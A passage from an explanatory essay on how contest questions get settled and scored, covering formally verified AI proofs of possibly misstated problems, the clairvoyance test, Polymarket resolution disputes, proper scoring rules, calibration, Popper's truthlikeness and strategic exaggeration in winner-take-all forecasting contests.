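The logician Alfred Tarski proved a theorem in the 1930s that explains much of this. Give every sentence of arithmetic its own code number, so that a formula about numbers can also be about sentences. Suppose some formula T of arithmetic held of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. By a method due to Kurt Gödel, one could then construct a sentence L such that

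L is true if and only if T does not hold of L's code number.

If L is true, then T holds of its number, so L is false. If L is false, then T does not hold of its number, so L is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such formula exists, and arithmetical truth cannot be defined within arithmetic.

It follows that no computer program can correctly report, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is true. Arithmetic formulas can describe what any program does, so if such a program existed, the formula for "this program answers 'true' when given *n*" would be the T that Tarski ruled out.

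Proofs have the same limit. If a program can recognise a set of axioms, and only true sentences follow from them, then some true sentence has no proof from those axioms. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any sentence is true by going through all possible proofs until it found a proof of the sentence or of its negation. One of the two is true, so the search would always end. But no program can decide every sentence. Adding axioms can make the unproved sentence provable, but the same argument applies to the new list.

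These theorems support premise 3 of the objection, that truth has no objective measure, if it means that no single method settles every question. They are a much weaker argument against a contest, because an organiser has to settle only the questions in the contest. Many of these can be easy, and for the hard ones the rules can award a point only for finding a proof, as Epoch AI's do, though there is then a risk that nobody scores. Set theory can also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem doesn't rule out, but the definition doesn't provide a way to find out which sentences are true.

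### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot verify that the statement it checks is the one people meant. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that humans still have to confirm that.

A good example is Erdős problem 124, which Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved in Lean in November 2025. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(3 − 1), 1/(4 − 1) and 1/(7 − 1) add up to at least 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power used at most once.

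If 1 counts as a power of each (3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰), the available powers in order of size are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. For instance, the entries before 9 add up to 17. If they can make every total up to 17, including 9 extends the range to 26, and the next entry, 16, extends it again. The condition on the fractions ensures that each new entry extends the range without leaving gaps, so every whole number can be written this way.

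The version in the original 1996 paper leaves out the low powers, including the three 1s, so the list starts at 3 and the easy argument fails at once. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, commented on the result in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users. He explained that Aristotle had solved the easier version and had apparently not addressed the harder one. Erdős had posed the easier version in two obscure collections in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

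Bloom thought Erdős might simply have miswritten the problem, though he called this pure speculation. If so, the Lean statement matched Erdős's words but not his intention, and the proof was still correct. In a contest, Aristotle should probably get the point, because contestants can only answer the question they are given, but the organiser would have learned less than the headline suggested. Epoch AI took most of its statements from an open library of formal conjectures. For the 17 problems not in the library, it generated statements automatically and had Bloom check each one against the original, so even this contest relies on an expert's reading of what Erdős meant.

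### A settled theorem and an unsettled prize

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether the equations' solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them is enough. In A and B, solutions always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In C and D, blowup can happen, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

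On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found it about 88 hours after the effort began, and another model needed 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean.

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that this settled the problem as Clay wrote it. But most experts usually state the problem without a force, and some might say that OpenAI found a loophole. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the version with a force less interesting and says that mathematicians expected it to be much easier. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI to prove blowup without a force, also in Lean.

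The Lean proof did not settle whether OpenAI's paper was right either. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that, in one lemma, the Lean version uses information about one more derivative than the written version to control the same quantity. A judge awarding marks for the written argument would therefore still have to read it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, a question no proof checker can decide.

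Credit was much harder to settle. About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had announced a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had checked that proof in Lean on 22 August. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September because of a rumour that later turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Buckmaster believes OpenAI's run followed the approach he and Alpöge were using. Alpöge has said that OpenAI's proof looks more like another Euler proof the two of them had.

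Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into an OpenAI coding tool. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a stronger denial, that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes were Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose earlier method both teams built on.

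According to *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Olga Holtz argued that checking in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof, but it doesn't record who had the idea or what a model had learned from other people's drafts. To award a prize for solving the problem first and independently, an organiser would have to look at emails, logs and training data, much of which only the parties hold. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the million dollars.

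### Questions a clairvoyant could answer

Suppose a forecasting contest in early 2026 had asked whether anyone would solve the Navier–Stokes problem by the end of September. Someone who knew every fact about that month, including every line of OpenAI's proof, would still have to ask whether a solution with an outside force counted.

A question passes what forecasters call the clairvoyance test if someone who knew all the facts, past and future, but not what its author was thinking, could answer it without asking for clarification. The idea goes back to the decision analyst Ronald Howard. "Will the economy do well next year?" fails because the person would have to ask what counts as doing well. "Will somebody publish a Lean proof of statement C by 30 September?" does much better, though the person might still ask what counts as publishing.

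The question about rain on the day Caesar was born more or less passes too, but an organiser also needs a way to find out the answer.

Direct observation is usually the best way to settle a question when people can watch the event. The contestants have to trust the observers' eyesight and honesty, and any instruments they use. They also have to agree on what would count, since two people who both see clearly can disagree about whether a few drops are rain. More witnesses reduce errors from carelessness, but they don't help much with a vague word or a faulty instrument.

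When nobody can observe the answer directly, the organiser can name a data source in advance. Contestants then have to trust the people who collect and publish the figures. They also accept the publisher's definitions, and any later corrections unless the rules specify which edition counts. The choice of source can change the answer greatly. For Lagos State in 2006, Nigeria's national census counted about 9 million people, while the state government counted about 17.5 million. Lagos State also covers a different area from the city. The earlier quiz question "What is the population of Lagos?" therefore fails the clairvoyance test. Asking what figure the 2006 national census gave for Lagos State would pass, and anyone can look that up, but a contestant who knows the true population may get it wrong.

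### Putting it to a vote

The weakest method is to let people vote, which organisers often keep as a fallback for when the wording or the source fails to settle the question. Polymarket, a website where people bet large sums on events by trading contracts, does this. Anyone can put down a deposit to propose a market's outcome, and others can put down their own deposits to dispute it. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't pay a small penalty.

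In May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The rules required a photograph or video of him "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June, and named a consensus of credible reporting as the source for the answer. On 24 June he appeared at a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt. Several news outlets called it a suit, but many traders disagreed. People had traded more than $200 million of contracts, but they stood to win or lose less than that because the same contract can change hands many times. After repeated disputes, the token holders voted in July that he had not worn a suit.

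Everybody could see the clothes, so more evidence would not have helped. The question fails the clairvoyance test because of the word "suit". The rules named news reports as the source but didn't say what to do if reporters used the word loosely or disagreed. The reward for voting with the majority may have made things worse, because a token holder who expected the others to vote no had a reason to vote no too, whatever Zelenskyy was wearing.

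The wording was much less to blame in another dispute, over whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April 2025. About $7 million had changed hands. In late March, with no deal agreed, the market settled as yes. One large holder had reportedly cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because, it said, the market had not failed. Ukraine and the United States signed an agreement on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

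The traders had accepted the procedure when they placed their bets, as Carse's finite game requires. The contracts paid out, but many losers never accepted that they had lost. A club playing for fun could probably have settled the question by letting three members vote on the suit. With this much money involved, the organiser needs voters with no stake in the answer, or a question that leaves them very little to decide.

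### Questions worth settling

An organiser can nearly always make a question easier to settle by narrowing it. The suit market's organiser could have asked whether the first BBC report on the summit would use the word "suit". That question could have been settled without a vote, but people would have been betting on a journalist's choice of words. People who followed the market presumably cared more about whether Zelenskyy was changing how he dealt with his allies, which is harder to settle than either question about the suit.

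Mathematics has this problem too, even though it has a firm way to settle questions. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in November 2025 that Lean's main library could not yet state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of Clay's million-dollar problems. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal, and the library defined the curves but neither quantity. Joseph Myers added that the open collection of formal conjectures, from which Epoch AI later took most of its statements, was massively biased towards areas where the definitions already existed. That gap closes as people add definitions. It is harder to deal with Bloom's point that many of Erdős's problems may have stayed open only because nobody had looked at them for decades. A contest can settle such problems correctly and still show little about who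 can do important mathematics.

A contest that rewards only correctness may not produce what mathematicians want, even when the theorem is important. Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in a Lean file that reportedly runs to about 17 million lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it as the least "digested" of the month's big results, because people still had to work out the proof's strategy. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but will need longer to understand why. Torres reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration calling AI companies' focus on benchmarks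 "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics.

Forecasting has a partial remedy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, recommends breaking a big question into a cluster of small ones. Nobody can settle whether relations between Ukraine and the United States are improving, but an organiser can ask whether the two will sign a minerals agreement by a certain date, whether their presidents will meet, and whether Congress will approve more aid. Each question can pass the clairvoyance test, and together the answers provide some evidence about the big question. How much evidence they provide depends on which small questions the organiser picks, and two reasonable organisers could pick different sets and get different winners.

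## Scoring how close an answer comes to the truth

A contest organiser who gives a point to everyone who correctly predicted rain treats a contestant who was 95% sure the same as one who was 55% sure. Asking for probabilities shows the difference, but a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so the organiser needs a rule for scoring how close it came. Contests between theories raise a similar problem, because every entry may be false and some still seem much closer to the truth than others.

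### Rules that reward a real belief

Suppose Dina thinks there is a 70% chance of rain on Friday. The simplest rule would penalize Dina by the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If Dina reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. But if Dina reports 1, the penalty is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is only 0.30. Under this rule, anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not should claim to be certain of it.

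In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the gap instead. If Dina reports *r*, the expected Brier penalty is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term on the right is zero when *r* = 0.7 and positive otherwise, so Dina minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 0.7. The penalty is then 0.21, compared with 0.30 if she claims certainty. The same algebra works for any belief *p*, with an expected penalty of (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

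Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. The simple gap between forecast and outcome is a linear score, which is improper "despite its intuitive appeal", as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

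The statistician I. J. Good proposed the other common rule, the logarithmic score, in 1952. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for someone who gave the outcome 100%, 0.69 for 50%, 4.6 for 1%, and infinite for someone who had ruled the outcome out. Dina's expected penalty is

−0.7 ln *r* − 0.3 ln(1 − *r*),

which is also lowest at *r* = 0.7, where its slope, −0.7/*r* + 0.3/(1 − *r*), is zero. Reporting 0.7 gives 0.61 and reporting 0.9 gives 0.76. Claiming certainty makes the expected penalty infinite.

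Organisers may want to cap that infinite penalty, but a cap can make the rule improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, shows this for a logarithmic score that treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.0005 chance of happening does better by reporting zero, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and slightly smaller if it doesn't. The Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, so it needs no cap.

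Even a strictly proper rule rewards honesty only if forecasters care about their expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that awarding a prize only for the top score can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. The official answers also have to be right, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says that wrong or ambiguous ones stop a rule from being strictly proper. If the organiser settles one question in ten the wrong way at random, a forecaster who is 99% sure of rain should report only about 89% (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1), which is the probability that the official answer will be rain.

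### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their forecasts imply. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a natural test of probabilities because one dry day can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong.

Suppose it rains on ten days out of twenty. Fay knows how often it rains at this time of year and says 50% every day. Gus says 80% on ten of the days and 20% on the other ten, and it rains on eight of the first group and two of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Gus's forecasts help people decide which days to hang out the washing. Hana divides up the days in the same way as Gus but says 100% and 0%, which is overconfident but still more useful than Fay's forecasts.

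The average Brier penalties are 0.25 for Fay, 0.16 for Gus and 0.20 for Hana. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split such an average into parts, a method that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies to AI forecasters:

Brier penalty = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for everyone. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. It is zero for Fay and (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 for both Gus and Hana. Miscalibration is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for Hana and zero for the others.

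Fay and Gus would tie in a contest that rewarded only calibration. *RCProb* (2026) notes the same problem in machine learning, where a model can get a small calibration error with uninformative probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on few outcomes, while keeping them calibrated. A proper score combines sharpness and calibration in a single number.

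The uncertainty term can still distort a contest with mixed questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a hypothetical set of 50 questions that are even bets and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who reports only these base rates gets an average Brier penalty of about 0.149. One who predicts the rare events perfectly but reports 50% on every even bet gets 0.125. A rival could match that by reporting 5% for every rare event and calling the even bets correctly 72% of the time, with 72% confidence. If the rare events are wars or epidemics, most people would rather have the forecaster who can predict them.

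### When the rule changes the winner

Suppose forecasters A and B each answer four yes-or-no questions. A has no idea and says 50% every time. B is almost certain every time and is right on three of the four. Lower penalties are better.

| Forecaster | Probability given to what happened | Total Brier penalty | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.000 | 2.77 |
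| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02 | 0.961 | 3.94 |

B wins on the Brier score and A wins on the logarithmic score. Nearly all of B's penalty comes from the last question under both rules. The Brier penalty for one question can't exceed 1, which is A's total Brier penalty for the contest, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit. If B had given the last outcome a 7% chance instead of 2%, B would have won under both rules.

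The two scores can also produce different winners in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model, each trained with a different scoring rule, on 965 new questions. The versions trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score they were trained on. Prophet Arena, a forecasting contest for language models described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), uses the Brier score, so a model that is occasionally very wrong can do better there than it would under the logarithmic score.

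Both rules are strictly proper, but that only guarantees that a forecaster who reports the true chances has the best expected score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that it doesn't determine how to rank two forecasters when neither reports the true chances.

Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared how some of the rules treat cautious and overconfident forecasts. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. Their expected Brier penalties are equal, because both are off by 10 points. The logarithmic score favours the cautious forecaster, whose expected penalty is 0.526, compared with 0.545 for the overconfident one. The spherical score favours the overconfident forecaster. Machete quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1971 that any criteria for choosing a rule must "arise out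 of departures of actual subjects from the ideal". An organiser should therefore consider which mistakes contestants are likely to make and which matter most.

### Grounds for choosing a rule

Philosophers have looked for a reason, independent of anyone's purposes, to prefer one scoring rule over the others. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proposed judging degrees of belief purely by their accuracy, meaning how close they come to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. Whether or not it rains, their squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while 50% confidence in each would give 0.50. They can therefore work out in advance that the 50% beliefs are more accurate.

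According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), if a measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper, any beliefs that break the laws of probability are less accurate, in every possible situation, than some set of beliefs that obeys them. Beliefs that obey the laws never have this defect. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew conclude that people who care about accuracy should obey the laws of probability. If they are right, the goal of truth gives some guidance even to people who cannot tell whether they have reached it, which is more than Rorty would have expected.

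The argument does much less to single out one rule. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew set out conditions that only the Brier score meets, but one of them is that inaccuracy must depend on straight-line distance from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* objects that they gave no reason for using straight-line distance instead of adding up the gaps. Another derivation of the Brier score starts from differences between degrees of belief, but starting from ratios would allow the logarithmic score. The original argument also has a problem if several measures are legitimate, because someone with incoherent beliefs may find that different replacements are better on each measure, and that those that are better on one are risky on another.

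A more practical approach is to consider how people will use the forecasts. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. They will take it whether the forecast is 30% or 90%, but not if it is 10%. Other people act at other thresholds, and for each threshold we can calculate the loss from acting on a bad forecast. Every reasonably well-behaved proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives threshold *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a decision with a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% threshold.

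This makes the logarithmic score a better choice when the forecasts will guide precautions against rare disasters. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives an example in which the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%, even though a forecast of zero would give a city no reason to prepare. The paper suggests that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous.

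*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives another argument for the logarithmic score. If the questions are independent, multiplying the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened gives their probability for the whole set of outcomes, and the logarithmic score ranks forecasters by this product. In the earlier example, A gave the four outcomes together a probability of 0.0625 and B gave them only 0.019. By this standard A understood the four events better, even though A had no idea whether any of them would happen. The total penalty is also the same whether the organiser asks about two independent events separately or as one combined event.

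*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the choice between proper scoring rules a value judgment, which seems right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together. That is good advice for a researcher, but an organiser with one prize has to pick a rule and announce it before the contest. The result is then an objective measure of how well the forecasts did on that rule, though a loser may fairly say that another rule would have been better.

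### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

Probabilities help with questions whose possible answers the organiser can list in advance. But scientists often propose theories, and the whole truth may not be among them. Karl Popper thought that even the best scientific theories are probably false, but that science still makes progress. For both to be right, some false theories must be closer to the truth than others, a property he called verisimilitude and later philosophers often call truthlikeness. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes Popper's example of Einstein's theory of gravity, which people may have reason to think is false but a better approximation than Newton's. Popper added that he only wanted to say what being closer to the truth means, and was not offering a criterion for telling when one theory is closer, any more than there is a criterion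 for truth.

His definition divides a theory's logical consequences into the true ones, called its truth content, and the false ones, called its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and either A has an extra truth or B has an extra falsehood.

Popper's definition works for true theories. "There are between 7 and 9 planets" is closer to the truth than "there are 0 or more planets", because it has more true consequences and neither statement has any false ones. But in 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that the definition never ranks one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short version of the proof.

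Suppose A and B are both false, and A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence *f*. Then "*a* and *f*" follows from A, and it is false because *f* is false. It doesn't follow from B, because if it did, *a* would too. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and A is not closer to the truth than B.

Suppose instead that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks. Let *f* be any false consequence of A. The statement "if *f* then *g*" is true, since standard logic counts an "if" statement with a false first half as true. The statement follows from B, because *g* does. It doesn't follow from A, because A implies *f*, so it would then also imply *g*, which it lacks. So B has a truth that A lacks, and A is not closer in this case either.

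For example, on a hot, rainy and windy day, the theory "it is cold and rainy" has a true consequence that the theory "it is cold" lacks, namely "it is rainy". But it also has an extra false consequence, "it is cold and rainy" itself. Under Popper's definition, it therefore doesn't count as closer to the truth than "it is cold".

Popper considered comparing theories by their true consequences alone. But by that measure, a false theory counts as closer to the truth whenever someone adds a claim that doesn't already follow from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), somebody who thinks there are nine planets could get closer to the truth by adding that they are all made of green cheese.

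### Counting mistakes

Tichý instead proposed counting a theory's mistakes about a few basic features. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and those are the only features that matter. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, "cold, dry and windy" contains two, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. This gives the ranking most people would expect, and it is how a teacher would mark a three-question quiz.

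A theory that leaves some features open is harder to score. Tichý and Graham Oddie favour averaging the number of mistakes over all the possibilities the theory allows. "Hot and rainy" allows a windy day (no mistakes) and a still day (one mistake), so it scores 0.5. A theory with no content allows all eight kinds of weather and scores 1.5. "Hot, rainy and still" is false but scores 1, so a mostly correct answer beats an empty one.

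Averaging also has some strange results. "Hot or dry" is true and more informative than saying nothing, yet both score 1.5. Adding a third option to make "hot, dry or windy" leaves the statement true but less informative, yet gives it a better score, 1.43.

Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that avoids this. It counts the mistakes in each possibility the theory allows, adds the smallest count to the total, and halves the result. Making a true theory more informative, while keeping it true, then always improves the score. But "cold and dry" gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, while "cold, dry and still" gets (3 + 3)/2 = 3, so someone who has already made two mistakes can improve their score by adding a third. Averaging ranks these two theories the other way round, with 2.5 for "cold and dry" and 3 for "cold, dry and still".

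Some philosophers have hoped to combine the best features of the different approaches. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that this is barely possible and sacrifices too much. An account that meets both the strict requirements of the error-counting approach and those of a content-based approach is as trivial as Popper's definition.

### Minnesotan weather

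Miller's more basic objection to counting mistakes is that the count depends on the vocabulary. For example, we could call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. On the day in question, the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which implies that it is rainy and windy.

Suppose Ben thinks the weather is cold, rainy and windy, and Cleo thinks it is cold, dry and still. In the new vocabulary, Ben thinks it is cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, while Cleo thinks it is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

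| Contestant | Belief | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cleo | cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The two vocabularies describe the same eight kinds of weather. Ben would win a quiz on whether it was hot, rainy and windy, and Cleo would win one on whether it was hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. So the choice between two of Tetlock's clusters of small questions can decide who wins, even when both clusters contain the same information.

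Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one vocabulary, because Miller's definitions work in both directions. We could call "Minnesotan" artificial because it is defined in terms of our ordinary words, but someone who grew up with the other vocabulary could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and call "rainy" artificial for the same reason.

One serious reply is that only some words pick out real divisions in nature. Rain makes the ground wet on hot and cold days alike, whereas Minnesotan weather has no obvious effect of its own. If science can discover which properties really cause things, there is a fact about which mistakes to count. But perhaps nobody knows yet which properties these are. Learning only that it is raining is a reason to think Ben is closer to the truth than Cleo if rain is one of these properties, but not if they might include being Minnesotan.

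Tichý and Oddie have defended a more radical reply, that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In the first, changing "hot, rainy and windy" to "cold, rainy and windy" takes one step. In the second, what is supposed to be the same change takes three. If these distances are part of what defines a possibility, at least one of the translations must be wrong. This avoids the contradiction, but it has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could look at the same sky and hold what seem to be the same beliefs, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Oddie co-wrote, admits that the reply may not be satisfactory by itself, and that a realist may have to say that some vocabularies are simply better than others.

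Niiniluoto is more willing to let closeness depend on the question people are asking and what they want to know. This is less ambitious but probably enough for a competition. A farmer who asks about heat, rain and wind has a reason to count mistakes about those three things. Once the organiser has chosen the questions, anybody who marks Ben's answers will find one mistake, so the count is reliable and independent of the marker. It is valid if the questions match what the organiser wanted to measure. Changing the vocabulary can reorder the wrong answers, but it never puts one of them above the whole truth, because a contestant who says "hot, rainy and windy" makes no mistakes in either vocabulary.

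### Credit for near misses

An organiser can avoid Miller's problem by asking for probabilities on the eight complete descriptions of the weather. Exactly one of them comes true, whatever words the contestants use, so the Brier score doesn't depend on their vocabulary. But the score also gives no credit for being nearly right. If Ben and Cleo are each certain of their own description, they get the same score, because both gave the true description a probability of zero.

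Oddie thinks the usual measures of accuracy have a serious defect, because they can give the worse score to the person who is closer to the truth. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose one person is certain that it has two, and another is torn equally between two and three. Oddie considers the first person closer to the truth, because two is closer to one than three is. But adding the squared errors for the answers one, two and three gives the first person 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the second 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and a higher total means lower accuracy. Joyce had considered a similar case, in which Kepler thought planets move in ellipses and Copernicus favoured circles, and neither was exactly right. Joyce argued that Kepler's mistake led to more true beliefs about other things, such as how the Earth's distance from the Sun changes with the seasons, so the total score would still favour Kepler.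 Oddie disputes that this works in general.

Weather forecasters faced the same question with quantities such as temperature. Some statisticians argue that a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened. Among strictly proper rules for questions with more than two answers, only the logarithmic score does this. According to Gneiting and Raftery, atmospheric scientists disagreed and developed rules that give credit for nearby values. The best known is the ranked probability score, which adds up Brier penalties for a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flag has at most one star and whether it has at most two. It gives the person who was certain of two stars a smaller penalty (1) than the undecided person (1.25), as Oddie would want.

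The ranked probability score is proper, but it doesn't always reward a move towards the truth. Suppose the right answer is 3, and a forecaster puts 90% on 2 and 10% on 5. The penalty is 0.83. Moving the 10% from 5 to 2, which is closer to 3, raises the penalty to 1. Oddie has argued that, given some weak assumptions, any proper rule will have cases like this. If so, an organiser can't have a rule that both rewards honest probabilities and always gives credit for being closer.

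With quantities, contestants will at least agree that 2 is closer to 1 than 3 is, but they may still disagree about which of two guesses on opposite sides of the answer is closer. Suppose they are asked what population the 2006 census gave for Lagos State, and they guess 6 million and 13 million. The census figure was about 9 million. If the organiser scores by difference, the first guess wins, because it is off by 3 million and the second is off by 4 million. If the organiser scores by ratio, the second guess wins, because it is only 1.44 times the census figure, while the census figure is 1.5 times the first guess.

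## Turning scores into a winner

Most forecasting contests add up each entrant's scores, usually under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and give the prize to whoever did best. A proper rule rewards honesty in people who want a good score, but it may not in people who want first prize, because they need to beat everyone else. The best score may also be due to luck, since the number of questions is limited.

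### A prize for first place

Suppose ten forecasters all think there is a 70% chance of rain on Friday, and nine of them report 70%. If the tenth does too, all ten tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of the prize. If the tenth reports 80% instead, the expected Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.22. But the tenth then has the best score if it rains, so the chance of winning goes up to 70%. Even reporting 69% would give the tenth a better chance than the honest 70%, because the tenth would win alone if it stayed dry, which has a 30% chance.

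Honesty can even leave the best forecaster with no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice could get a 50% chance of winning by reporting either 0% or 100%.

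The standard model of this problem comes from Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. Two forecasters report on one event, and each cares about both a payment from a proper scoring rule and a bonus for beating the other. A parameter sets how much the bonus matters. Lichtendahl and Winkler worked out the best reply to an honest rival and what happens when both forecasters want to win. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. For example, suppose a forecaster believes the event is 80% likely and their rival reports 90%. If they report 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95%, they win if it does happen, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%.

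Exaggeration makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and it misleads anyone who takes their reports at face value. Someone who knows how much the forecasters are exaggerating can correct for it, but an organiser rarely knows that.

Contestants do choose entries for their chance of placing well. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to predict the results of US college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues quote his explanation that he modeled the games, modeled what the other contestants would submit, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. They object that this strategy distorts the forecasts and takes effort away from predicting the games.

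Paying every contestant in proportion to their score would remove the problem. But a single large prize is simpler to pay and attracts more attention, as Netflix found when it offered a million dollars for the best predictions of film ratings.

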